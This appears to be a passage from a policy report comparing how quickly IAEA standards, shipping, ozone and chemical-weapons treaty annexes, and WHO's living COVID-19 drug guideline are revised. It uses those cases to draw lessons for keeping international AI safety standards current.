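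The IAEA also gave up some control, because it does not decide when IEC or IEEE revises a standard or what the new version contains. Governments that have a formal chance to comment on an IAEA guide may have nobody on the engineering committees. The guide's drafters also tried not to contradict existing engineering standards, because a conflict could have forced the other bodies to change theirs. The IAEA kept some influence by attending the committees' meetings, and members of those committees helped to write the guide.

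Relying on another body helps only if that body keeps its own texts current. Johnson and Duchac cite a 2006 IEC standard on nuclear safety software. That standard was ten years old when the new guide came out. The annex can also go out of date, because somebody has to update the list when IEC or IEEE publishes something new.

For AI, the equivalent would be an international standard that requires a current test of dangerous capabilities and lets a specialist body choose the test. But the specialist body could make the standard much easier to pass by changing the test, so the international body would need at least the right to see each change in advance and reject it.

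Another annex to SSG-39 came from a compromise. In November 2012 the nuclear safety committee rejected the draft because its members disagreed on three topics: how to determine the reliability of digital systems, how to check whether one fault could disable several safety systems at once, and when a plant needs a backup system of a different design. Three months later, experts agreed to move all three into an annex that is for information only. This allowed work on the guide to continue, but left it without agreed recommendations on three important questions about digital safety. AI drafters could easily do the same with their hardest questions, such as how much evidence of safety is enough.

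### A review every two years

The IAEA first published its transport regulations in 1961. It later reviewed and revised them on a ten-year cycle, according to WNTI's *Radioactive Materials Transport* (2006). The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile* (2022) describes the present policy, which the Board adopted in May 2005. The agency reviews the regulations every two years but revises them only if the transport committee decides that the proposed changes are important enough for safety. One serious problem can justify a revision, as can many smaller ones combined.

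The agency published editions in 2012, 2018 and 2025, so most reviews under this policy cannot have led to a new edition. A strict two-year timetable would have produced about six reviews over that period, but only two new editions followed the first. The agency may also have missed the timetable. The Health Physics Society's *IAEA SSR-6 on Safe Transport Published* (2018) reported the 2018 edition in July of that year, and the review that led to the next edition opened 40 months later.

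That review began in November 2021 with a call for proposals, and states submitted 304 proposals. A year later the committee decided that the changes justified a new edition, according to the IAEA. The agency planned to publish it in June 2025 but published it six months late, in December. All of that delay had occurred by January 2024, when the agency sent the draft out for comment. The Fukushima amendments were at least 21 months late, so a regular cycle does seem to help the agency keep to a schedule, although two projects are limited evidence.

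The fixed schedule also shut out late ideas. During the consultation, a reviewer asked the agency to reorganise the regulations under overarching requirements, as in its other standards. The IAEA (2024) refused, partly because the idea did not suit such detailed rules. It added that it would consider only proposals sent in by 18 March 2022, and that too little time remained for such a large change. In an earlier reply, the IAEA (2024) had put the idea off until the next revision.

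Nearly 45 months passed between that deadline and publication. In the evidence-age formula, L for a new proposal was therefore almost 45 months, much longer than the 13.5 to 22.5 months that the manual's minimum times imply. The time between the last two editions was about 89 months. If the 2025 edition lasts as long, the average evidence age will be

45 + 89/2 = 89.5 months,

or about seven and a half years. (Drafters can still use newer data when they work on a proposal they have already accepted, so some parts of the text will be fresher than this.) The two-year review does little to lower the average, because a review that changes nothing leaves the old evidence in place.

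The United Nations keeps to a two-year cycle in the same field. Its recommendations on transporting dangerous goods cover radioactive material as well as explosives, chemicals and other hazards. According to WNTI, a subcommittee of government experts meets about twice a year to discuss amendments. Every second December the main committee agrees on a new edition, which comes out the following year. In December 2005 only 26 countries had a vote on the subcommittee. It probably helps that a small group meets often and that everyone expects a new edition, so nobody has to prove that one is needed. An AI body could copy this timetable, but it would have to persuade the countries without a vote to accept the results.

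### Which edition a peer review uses

According to the IAEA's manual, the standards bind the agency's own peer reviews, and staff mark the old edition as superseded when a new one comes out. A review mission would therefore normally use the latest published edition, even if an update has been delayed. Between 2012 and 2016, the official text for reviewing a reactor's design did not take the Fukushima accident into account.

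The IAEA can ask new questions before it publishes a new edition of a standard. After Fukushima, it offered peer reviews of countries' assessments of extreme natural hazards and added lessons from the accident to its reviews of how plants operate. Reviewers could then point out a weakness years before the standard covered it, though they had less authority to insist on a remedy.

Follow-up missions check what a country or plant has done about each earlier finding, which is more complicated if the standard has changed since the first visit. Suppose a mission in 2014 found that a regulator had too few staff, and a follow-up team arrived in 2017. By then the standard also required the regulator to be able to deal directly with its counterparts abroad. A regulator that had hired enough people would have fixed the old problem but might still fall short of the new rule. Reporting both as one result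 would understate the regulator's progress. The fair approach is to judge each old finding against the edition of the standard used at the time and report any new shortfall separately.

With AI, the standard would have changed by almost every follow-up visit. If a living document changed every six months, a team returning after two years would find four newer versions. Reviewers would have to state which version each finding was based on.

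Lessons from missions can also lead to changes in the standards, but slowly. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* volume on commissioning and operation mentions an update that reflected feedback from member states and from the agency's own safety work. Under the manual, staff collect such feedback in a report that supports the proposal for a revision, which then goes through the ordinary procedure. If a mission finds a badly worded requirement, correcting it takes at least 31.5 months from when someone starts writing the proposal, even as an addendum. Until then, later missions have to work with the same wording.

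## Treaty annexes that change without a new treaty: ships, ozone and chemical weapons

The IAEA takes years to change its standards even though, for most purposes, they don't bind states. Amending a treaty, which does bind them, is usually harder. Governments agree on new wording, then each must formally accept, or ratify, it, which often means passing a law at home. The amendment takes effect only once enough governments have ratified it. A government that supports a change can still take years to ratify it because its parliament has more urgent things to do.

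The 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) proved hard to update. Under its amendment rule, which the legal database i-law reproduces, a change took force twelve months after two thirds of the member governments had accepted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for the treaty, explains in IMO's *Conventions* that such rules normally required more acceptances than bringing the treaty itself into force. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to SOLAS between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. In 1974 governments put all six into a new convention, which took force in May 1980, more than 13 years after the 1966 amendments were adopted.

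The 1974 convention has a faster procedure for amending most of its technical content. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties also let governments make some changes without ratifying those changes, each in a different way.

### Ships: silence counts as consent

Most of the technical rules in SOLAS are in an annex, which governments can change by tacit acceptance. This means that an amendment binds states on a set date unless enough of them object in time. i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974, as Amended* gives the steps in full:

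1. A government proposes an amendment, and IMO circulates it at least six months before discussing it.
2. The Maritime Safety Committee, which for this purpose is open to every SOLAS government, adopts it by two thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of all SOLAS governments must be present.
3. Governments have two years to object. The committee can choose a different period, but not less than one year.
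4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes force six months after the objection period ends.

An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption, or 24 from circulation, to enter into force. i-law lists more than 50 amendments adopted between 1981 and 2018, each with a date of entry into force. The fast rule does not cover changes to the treaty's articles or to the general provisions in Chapter I of the annex, which still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the governments.

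A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, even if it passes. Britain objected in December 1993 to an amendment that took effect the following October. If a government only needs more time, it can exempt itself for up to a year, as Panama did with one of the 1994 amendments.

A state that objects to an amendment can keep its old rule, but its shipowners may have trouble in foreign ports. Ships carry certificates that these ports normally accept as proof of compliance. If a state has objected, other governments no longer have to honour its certificates on that subject, but they must still honour those of a state that has only asked for a delay.

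Governments bring amendments into force more slowly than the treaty permits. In 2014 the committee restored a four-year cycle, under which most amendments take effect together, starting on 1 January 2020. According to IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014), an amendment adopted less than 18 months before one of these dates must wait for the next, so the delay after adoption can range from 18 to about 66 months. Fixed dates presumably help shipbuilders and national authorities, who would otherwise face new rules constantly. The committee can make an exception to the cycle after a serious accident or near miss, if similar incidents are likely and the existing rules are inadequate.

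This makes SOLAS less current than its legal procedure would suggest. Suppose that a rule changes once per cycle and that nobody adds new evidence after IMO circulates the draft, six months before adoption. With a well-timed amendment, the average evidence age is

6 + 18 + 24 = 48 months,

where 24 is half the interval between revisions. If the amendment just misses the deadline, the average is 6 + 66 + 24 = 96 months. The slow hypothetical standards body in the first section managed 54.

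A batch of amendments from May 2026, which includes rules for a new radio system for exchanging data between ships and shore, was reasonably well timed. IMO had circulated the drafts by early October 2025, and according to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the changes should count as accepted on 1 July 2027 and enter into force on 1 January 2028. For the code on dangerous goods, which is exempt from the four-year cycle, governments may apply the new version voluntarily a year before it binds them. An AI treaty could also allow early voluntary application, so that willing regulators don't have to wait for the others.

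### When the change is expensive

Tacit acceptance can begin only after governments have adopted an amendment, and a sufficiently controversial amendment may never be adopted. Since 2025, IMO has been trying to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. IMO drafted it as an amendment to its pollution treaty, MARPOL, which has a similar tacit acceptance rule with a minimum of 16 months between adoption and entry into force.

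The environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 and met again in October to adopt it. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, describes a dispute over the procedure. Some states wanted to use explicit acceptance, which could have delayed the rules well beyond 2027 or prevented them from ever entering into force. Several had also complained that a fund financed by charges on ships went beyond the scope of MARPOL, although IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could choose to use the treaty this way.

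The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that the meeting voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. The meeting never voted on which procedure to use. The framework's supporters also had to consider that states with more than half of the world's tonnage could overturn a narrow victory by objecting in writing.

A year later the argument about scope continued. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several delegations considered any mandatory contribution outside the relevant annex. The committee again held no vote. It approved the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker in several ways. For example, companies might be able to meet their targets by investing in projects from which they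 expect a return. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that the rules would now enter into force in 2029 instead of 2027. IMO's Secretary-General defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing the issue could make the later work on guidelines and certification harder.

The same organisation had passed the radio rules easily in May. Governments seem willing to treat silence as consent when a change is technical and fairly inexpensive. When it threatens an important industry, they dispute the content, then the procedure, and then whether the treaty covers the subject. If the computing threshold at which an AI developer needs permission to release a model were lowered, governments would probably treat the change more like the carbon price, even though it would look like a technical edit. Delegates and journalists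 could at least see what had changed in the shipping rules, and Tonga attached its objections to the draft, so nobody weakened the rules quietly.

### Ozone: adjustments that bind everyone

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten these limits through decisions called adjustments, which they do not have to ratify. Under *Article 2* of the treaty, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, adjustments can change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the Protocol already controls, and the figures for how much each chemical harms the ozone layer or the climate.

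The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment with two thirds of the votes overall, including a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest. It takes effect six months after the depositary, the UN official who looks after the treaty, sends out the decision, unless the decision sets another date.

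From then on an adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. They agreed to this when they ratified the treaty, which includes Article 2. Unlike SOLAS, the Protocol does not let members opt out of individual changes. A dissenting state can propose a different adjustment later or withdraw from the Protocol.

Originally, a majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers could block a change together. In 1990 the members replaced this requirement with separate majorities for developing and developed countries. This change needed an amendment, which countries must ratify, rather than an adjustment. The new rule is in the London Amendment, whose text UNEP publishes.

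Adjustments must be based on scientific and technical assessments. Under Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the members must reassess their controls at least every four years. At least a year before each reassessment, they appoint expert panels to report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of alternatives. The panels can't change a limit, but their reports go to a meeting that can. The *International AI Safety Report* also summarises evidence for governments, but no treaty body has to consider changing a rule when a new edition comes out.

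The members of the Montreal Protocol adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it took effect for all members on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The first set, adopted in London in 1990, took a similar time, a little over eight months, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

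A later, much more ambitious adjustment covered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which manufacturers had adopted in air conditioners, refrigerators and foams as replacements for other chemicals. The United States proposed a faster phase-out on 14 March 2007, according to EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*. There were six proposals in all, and the members reached agreement at a meeting that ended on 21 September. EFCTC, a fluorocarbon industry group, expected the new rules to take force before June 2008, less than 15 months after the American proposal.

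Developing countries had faced a freeze in 2016 and no cuts until a complete phase-out in 2040. The adjustment moved the freeze to 2013 and added cuts of 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 and 97.5% by 2030. The members could therefore make substantial changes without sending anything to their parliaments.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol still need a full amendment to control a new chemical. The Beijing Amendment, which added bromochloromethane, dates from 1999 and entered into force in 2002, according to a United Nations collection of the treaty's texts. Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) required the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) shows that this amendment also lets later adjustments change the figures for these chemicals' warming potential. Governments therefore need the slow amendment procedure once for each new group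 of chemicals, and can use the faster adjustment procedure after that. But industry can adopt a new chemical long before the treaty covers it.

### Chemical weapons: one objection sends it to everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The lists in its Annex on Chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and let inspectors see. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules.

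Article XV sets out a simplified procedure for changing the annex. A state sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no state objects within another 90 days, the change counts as approved. If any state objects, the annual Conference, where every member has a vote, decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The change takes effect for all members 180 days after the OPCW notifies them of its approval. If no state objects, the procedure takes about a year.

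The procedure took longer the first time members used it to add chemicals. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Soviet Union had developed these agents during the Cold War, but they were not on Schedule 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. On 16 October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of them, according to OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia then proposed its own list.

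The Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected, so the decision went to the Conference. After what the Arms Control Association calls "months of wrangling", the members compromised by adopting both sides' proposals on 27 November 2019. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that both decisions passed by consensus. Together they added five families of chemicals, by Chemistry World's count, including the Novichoks and some carbamate nerve agents.

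The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the joint proposal. Reaching agreement took 407 days, notifying the members took 13, and the fixed waiting period took 180. The OPCW issued its *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) during the waiting period, so governments had nearly five months to learn what they would have to declare.

The members might not have reached consensus. In 2018 they had voted to let the OPCW identify who was behind chemical attacks, although several states opposed this. CBW Events, which reports on the OPCW's meetings, notes that the vote came at a political cost. Russia could delay the joint proposal on the schedules but couldn't veto it if two thirds of the members were prepared to vote for it. That probably made an agreement more attractive to both sides.

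The procedure is fast once someone uses it, but these were the first additions since the treaty took effect in 1997, even though the Novichok agents were older than the treaty. Listing a chemical also publishes its structure, which may have been one reason the agents were left off. AI standards could face the same problem, since describing a newly discovered way around safeguards would also publicize it. The convention's general ban made the Salisbury attack illegal even before the agents were listed, and their absence from the schedules affected only declarations and inspections.

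| | SOLAS technical annex | Ozone adjustments | Annex on Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two thirds of the governments voting in the safety committee | All members by consensus, or two thirds with separate majorities of developing and developed countries | The Council if no state objects, otherwise the Conference |
| What they can change | Technical rules outside Chapter I | Cuts, dates and harm figures for chemicals already controlled | Lists of chemicals to declare and inspect |
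| Minimum time from proposal to force | 24 months | 12 months, plus time for the meeting and notice | About 12 months |
| Whom the change binds | Every member that has not objected | Every member | Every member |
| What a dissenting state can do | Stay out, or delay for a year | Vote against it, or leave the treaty | Force a decision by the Conference, vote against it, or leave |

### Would this work for AI?

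All three procedures depend on an existing treaty. States accept new rules without ratifying each one because they ratified the procedure for making them. A state that has never agreed to treat silence as consent isn't bound by an AI standard just because it didn't object. An international body could still call part of a voluntary standard an annex and change it every month, which would keep the text current but wouldn't give it any more legal force.

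No worldwide treaty yet sets safety duties for the developers of frontier models, and negotiating one would take time. The 1974 SOLAS convention took five and a half years to enter into force after governments adopted it. An annex that can be amended quickly therefore helps keep an agreement current but does little to help governments reach one. Regional or national law can also serve as the parent text. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets thresholds that the European Commission may change.

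IMO's new code for autonomous ships, including those that use AI, is a useful test of how quickly rules can be made under an existing treaty. The code follows nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and trials. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it took effect in July 2026 as a voluntary text. IMO plans to collect experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that into force on 1 January 2032. Tacit acceptance accounts for only the last 18 months, the minimum under SOLAS. Working out what the rules should be takes most of the time. The long trial period may be sensible for ships, but an AI standard on the same schedule would become binding several generations of models after its first draft.

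The existing annexes also cover things that are relatively easy to identify. A laboratory can determine whether a sample contains a listed chemical, and an inspector can check whether a lifeboat's release gear works. Training compute is perhaps the closest AI equivalent, although it doesn't account for improvements developers make after training. Dangerous capabilities are harder to define. A test score depends on the tools a model may use and the effort put into the test. An annex that set a maximum score would need to specify both, and states could still disagree about the result.

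A chemical weapons schedule can last longer if it names families of chemicals instead of single compounds, because a small change to a molecule then doesn't take it off the list. An AI annex could similarly cover any method that gets a model to give prohibited help with a weapon, and list particular attacks only as examples. But the broader wording would give reviewers more room to disagree about what it covers.

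Drafters would also have to decide which changes count as adjustments. Under the ozone treaty, governments can quickly tighten a limit on a chemical they already control, but adding a new chemical requires ratification. If an AI treaty allowed adjustments only to a threshold for training compute, governments could lower that threshold within about a year, but they could not add one for the computing power a model uses while answering, because that would be a new quantity. To avoid this, the parent text could authorise limits on computing power in general, or on a defined set of dangerous capabilities, and leave the measures to the annex. Governments might hesitate to ratify such a broad text after opponents of the shipping charges argued that IMO was stretching MARPOL too far.

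Even a well-drafted annex would be too slow for some details. The ozone adjustments took effect about eight months after adoption, while OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of a coding test less than five months after making it. A binding annex is better suited to a threshold that might last two or three years, or to a rule about how a technical body chooses its tests.

Finally, negotiators would have to decide how much power the leading AI countries should have over changes. SOLAS lets states with half the world's shipping tonnage block an amendment. If an AI treaty counted computing power the same way, one or two countries could probably block anything. That might help persuade them to join, and a rule they rejected would be hard to enforce anyway. The ozone treaty's separate majorities give developing countries more protection, but the countries that host most frontier developers could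 be outvoted on rules that mainly affect them.

Tacit acceptance could also bind countries with few AI specialists to amendments that nobody in their governments had time to read. Six months' notice helps only if someone in the government can assess the proposal, so a treaty that relied on tacit acceptance would need to include funding for independent technical advice to these countries.

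## A living document that worked under pressure: the WHO guideline on COVID-19 drugs

Changing a treaty annex takes about a year at best, partly because governments need notice of rules that will bind them. Medical guidelines don't bind states, so a health body can change its advice as soon as its experts agree. Between September 2020 and January 2023, the World Health Organization (WHO) published 13 versions of its guideline on drugs for COVID-19, about one every ten weeks.

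### What makes a guideline living

The panel for an ordinary guideline searches the research once, agrees on its advice, publishes it and disbands. A living guideline needs people to keep working after publication. Some of them search for new studies continuously or at short intervals, and a standing panel is ready to meet again when they find something important. The guideline also needs a rule for when new evidence reopens a recommendation, and a number and date on each revision so that readers know which version they have. One of the fastest examples was in Australia, where a group of 32 health organisations updated its advice every week, according to *The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*.

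The rule for reopening a recommendation is probably the hardest part to get right, because it has to keep advice current without making the panel meet over every small study. WHO left this to the judgement of a standing steering committee, which considered how much evidence there was and whether more was likely soon. The committee could wait for a large trial that was about to report, but no particular finding automatically reopened a recommendation.

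### How WHO made its guideline

WHO chose a panel of clinicians, researchers and people who had had COVID-19, aiming for a balance of gender, geography and expertise (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*). A methods chair and a clinical chair led the discussions but could not vote. The other members tried to reach consensus and could vote if that failed, but they didn't need to vote on any of the recommendations they added or changed in November 2023. Outside reviewers also read the text, but WHO didn't need a meeting of governments to agree on it.

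WHO, The BMJ (a medical journal) and MAGIC, a non-profit foundation that supported the work, checked everyone's interests and judged that no panel member or chair had a financial conflict. That finding depended partly on what they counted as a conflict. A pharmacologist who presented evidence to the panel but was not a member had received personal fees from Gilead, which makes the COVID-19 drug remdesivir. He disclosed the fees, which he said were unrelated to COVID-19 research, and WHO decided there was no conflict. The disclosure is in Owen, Diaz and colleagues (2022), *WHO Living Guidelines on antivirals for COVID-19 are evidence-based*.

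Research teams gathered the evidence for the panel by maintaining two living network meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials and can compare drugs that nobody has tested directly against each other. When a new trial came out, the teams added it to an existing analysis. The BMJ's *WHO strongly advises against antibody treatments for covid-19 patients* notes that this lets researchers update evidence summaries that reviewers have already checked.

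The panel then used a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome from very low to high. It decided separately whether a recommendation should be strong or conditional. For example, the panel had only moderate certainty that corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, cut deaths among seriously ill patients by 3.4 percentage points. It still strongly recommended them because they were cheap, widely available and familiar to doctors. An AI standards body could likewise require an inexpensive precaution on inconclusive evidence, as long as it stated how uncertain the evidence was.

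WHO published each version on its website and on MAGIC's online platform, while The BMJ published a summary. The journal replaced the text of the same article each time and kept the old versions as supplements, so readers who followed an old citation found the newer advice.

### From trial result to recommendation

WHO began work on corticosteroids on 22 June 2020, when the British RECOVERY trial published a preliminary report, according to WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020). WHO issued its recommendation 72 days later, on 2 September. In the meantime, it worked with the investigators of seven trials to combine their data, so the panel didn't have to rely on RECOVERY alone.

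WHO took half as long to make a recommendation on remdesivir. Its own SOLIDARITY trial released results as a preprint on 15 October 2020, and 36 days later the second version of *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* conditionally advised against the drug. WHO did not wait for a journal to review the trial, although the panel and WHO's reviewers examined the evidence themselves.

These times can go into the evidence-age formula. With L between 36 and 72 days and an average of 72 days between versions, the average evidence age is between

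36 + 72/2 = 72 days and 72 + 72/2 = 108 days.

That is less than four months, compared with about seven and a half years for new proposals in the IAEA's transport regulations. However, this figure overstates how quickly WHO updated its advice, because each version reopened only a few of the recommendations. The advice against remdesivir stood for 17 months before WHO changed it for patients who were not yet severely ill but were likely to need hospital care. WHO therefore gave each recommendation its own date, since the date on the cover showed only when WHO had last changed any part of the guideline.

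The pace also slowed once the emergency had passed. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) dates the fourteenth version to November 2023, ten months after the thirteenth. The next edition came out 21 months later, in August 2025. The slower pace may have been reasonable if fewer important trials were reporting. To guard against neglect, at least one earlier version stated that the guidance would expire after two years unless WHO updated it.

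The fourteenth version also shows how a routine update can change a threshold. The panel had considered a drug's benefit important if it reduced a patient's risk of hospital admission by at least 6 percentage points. It lowered this threshold to 1.5 points, partly because serious illness had become less common and drugs were easier to get. The panel put the risk of admission for one group, which included people over 65, at 3%. No drug could have reduced that by 6 points, but a drug that halved it would just meet the new threshold. In this version, WHO conditionally recommended the antiviral nirmatrelvir/ritonavir for the group.

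The panel had found no research on how large a reduction patients considered important, so the threshold was a judgement. *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, by Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues, explains that WHO formally polled panel members about it. WHO also announced the change at the start of the summary, where readers were likely to see it. If an AI standards body changed a threshold in a routine update without these steps, it could weaken a safety duty and make the change look like a response to new evidence.

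### The sotrovimab reversal

Sotrovimab is an antibody that attaches to the virus and stops it from entering cells. In a trial from 2020–21, it reduced the risk of hospital admission or death by 79% in people with early infections, according to Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Sotrovimab versus usual care in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*. The virus's first omicron variant, BA.1, dominated worldwide by December 2021, and another, BA.2, soon followed.

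| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2022 | WHO conditionally recommends sotrovimab for high-risk patients |
| 25 March 2022 | The US regulator ends its authorisation in two regions where BA.2 causes most cases |
| 5 April 2022 | The US regulator ends it in the rest of the country |
| 22 April and 14 July 2022 | WHO publishes two more versions and keeps the recommendation |
| 16 September 2022 | WHO strongly recommends against sotrovimab |

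The US regulator, the FDA, acted because the authorised dose of sotrovimab was unlikely to work against BA.2. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Updates Sotrovimab Emergency Use Authorization* reproduces the notice that extended the decision to the whole country. WHO's recommendation stood for 245 days, 164 of them after that notice.

WHO released two versions in the meantime, so the delay must have come from deciding to reopen the recommendation or from weighing the evidence, not from publishing. WHO had already reacted to omicron in March 2022 by restricting another antibody treatment, casirivimab-imdevimab, to infections with other variants, as Scoop's *UN Health Agency Updates Guidelines On COVID-19 Therapeutics* reports.

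The panel decided that the results of the earlier sotrovimab trial remained accurate but no longer applied, because hardly anyone was still catching the variants in the trial. Similarly, a careful safety test of one AI model may be correct and still reveal little about the model that replaces it.

The panel judged that no clinical evidence showed sotrovimab working against the new variants, so WHO relied on laboratory tests of how much antibody it took to stop them. Wu, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *WHO’s Therapeutics and COVID-19 Living Guideline on mAbs needs to be reassessed*, disputed WHO's interpretation of these tests. Their London team found the drug 22 times weaker against BA.2 than against the original virus. But they argued that it should be enough, because its peak concentration in patients' blood was still 64 times the amount needed to stop half of the virus in the laboratory.

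Owen and colleagues used the same measurement to defend WHO's decision. They argued that a drug should stop 90% of the virus, which takes at least nine times as much antibody as stopping half. The drug also has to reach the lungs, where they put its concentration at no more than 12% of the level in the blood. Even at its peak, the ratio of the concentration in the lungs to the amount needed was therefore about

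64 × 0.12 / 9 = 0.85.

A ratio below 1 means there is too little of the drug. The ratio was 19 against the original virus. Owen and colleagues also pointed to a trial in which patients on a low dose of sotrovimab went to hospital more often than those on a higher dose. They expected the standard dose to have less effect on BA.2 than that low dose had on earlier variants.

Wu and colleagues also objected that withdrawing a drug was much easier than introducing one. WHO accepted laboratory evidence as grounds for dropping an antibody but wanted clinical trials before recommending a new one. New variants could replace each other within weeks, so a trial's results might be obsolete almost immediately. In the Francis Crick Institute's *Monoclonal antibodies remain effective against latest SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2022), one of the researchers stressed the need to protect the most vulnerable patients,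 some of whom could not take the alternatives. Britain kept sotrovimab for such patients, and VOA reported that the European regulator still recommended both antibody treatments.

Both sides had a point. Wu and colleagues cited health records from England in which patients given sotrovimab did better than those given another drug while BA.2 was common. Owen and colleagues replied that such comparisons can be biased, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Casirivimab-imdevimab had failed completely against BA.1, but Wu and colleagues had also found that one of its two antibodies worked again in the laboratory against later variants. A body that withdraws advice quickly therefore needs a way to restore it. But nobody had run a trial of that antibody alone at a useful dose.

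The first randomised trial of such an antibody in people admitted to hospital with omicron infections came out on 28 August 2025, almost three years after WHO's reversal. Abani and colleagues report on 1,723 patients in British hospitals, some of whom received twice the usual dose of sotrovimab. Among patients with high levels of viral protein in their blood, 23% of those given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 29% of those given only usual care. Across all patients the figures were 21% and 22%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The trial did not settle the earlier dispute, because WHO's advice was about the standard dose in people with milder illness. By the time the results came out, newer variants had become highly resistant to the drug.

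WHO's way of withdrawing advice may be more useful for AI safety than its way of giving it. A quick test that breaks a safeguard could be enough to suspend a standard's approval of it, while restoring the approval would require stronger evidence. A mistaken suspension would usually delay a product, which some people may depend on, whereas wrongly withdrawing a drug may deprive a patient of the only available treatment.

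### Most living reviews are less lively

WHO's guideline relied on living systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the studies on a question and add new ones as they appear. Researchers stop updating many such reviews soon after publication.

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 25 reviews published by Cochrane, a leading producer of medical evidence reviews. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one. Six reviews were due for an update every four to six months, and one team kept to that schedule.

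De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for the Australian guidelines. The reviews were missing 119 of the 241 relevant trials, and those 119 trials had more than 36,000 participants between them. The reviews' conclusions may still be right. Some authors said that their findings still held or that doctors no longer used the drug, but they had no good way to tell readers this. Only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living gave readers a way to find studies that had appeared since publication.

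De Silva and colleagues also interviewed six authors who together had worked on 14 of the reviews. They described lost funding, fading commitment, slow editors and the work of sorting through search results. As the pandemic eased, people went back to their normal jobs. The publication dates support the complaint about editors. Of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 came out within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did.

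The problem goes beyond one publisher. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* surveyed 76 living reviews and found a median of two publications each, counting protocols, which only describe a planned review. The researchers' plan, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, considers a review no longer living if it has gone three times its planned interval without an update. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports that 42% of the reviews with a schedule had lapsed by that measure. None of these had a notice that updates had stopped.

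Staff time is hard to estimate in advance. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot reviews and interviewed 27 people who worked on them. Teams had 3 to 300 new records to check each month, and individual authors spent from 5 minutes to 32 hours. A standards body would have to pay for enough staff to cover the busiest months.

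Some teams do keep updating their reviews. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that searched for studies every month for two years and published three full updates.

A living review may be more current than an ordinary one even when its updates are far apart. In De Silva and colleagues' study, the median time from search to publication was 152 days, and updates typically came 410 days apart in the reviews that received them, which implies that the evidence was about a year old on average. *Living systematic reviews in rehabilitation science can improve evidence-based healthcare* reports that an ordinary review takes almost a year from first search to publication and that Cochrane reviews are typically updated after about three years, which implies an average age of roughly 30 months. Both averages are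 rough and leave out the many reviews that are never updated. The greater danger with a living review is that readers may trust the label without checking the date.

### Keeping track of versions

Frequent revision also makes work for the people who use a guideline. WHO divided its COVID-19 advice among three living documents, covering treatment drugs, preventive drugs and general care. A hospital that wanted all the current advice had to check all three for updates. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2023) point out in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)* that the BMJ stopped carrying new versions after November 2023, so readers who had relied on the journal had to look elsewhere.

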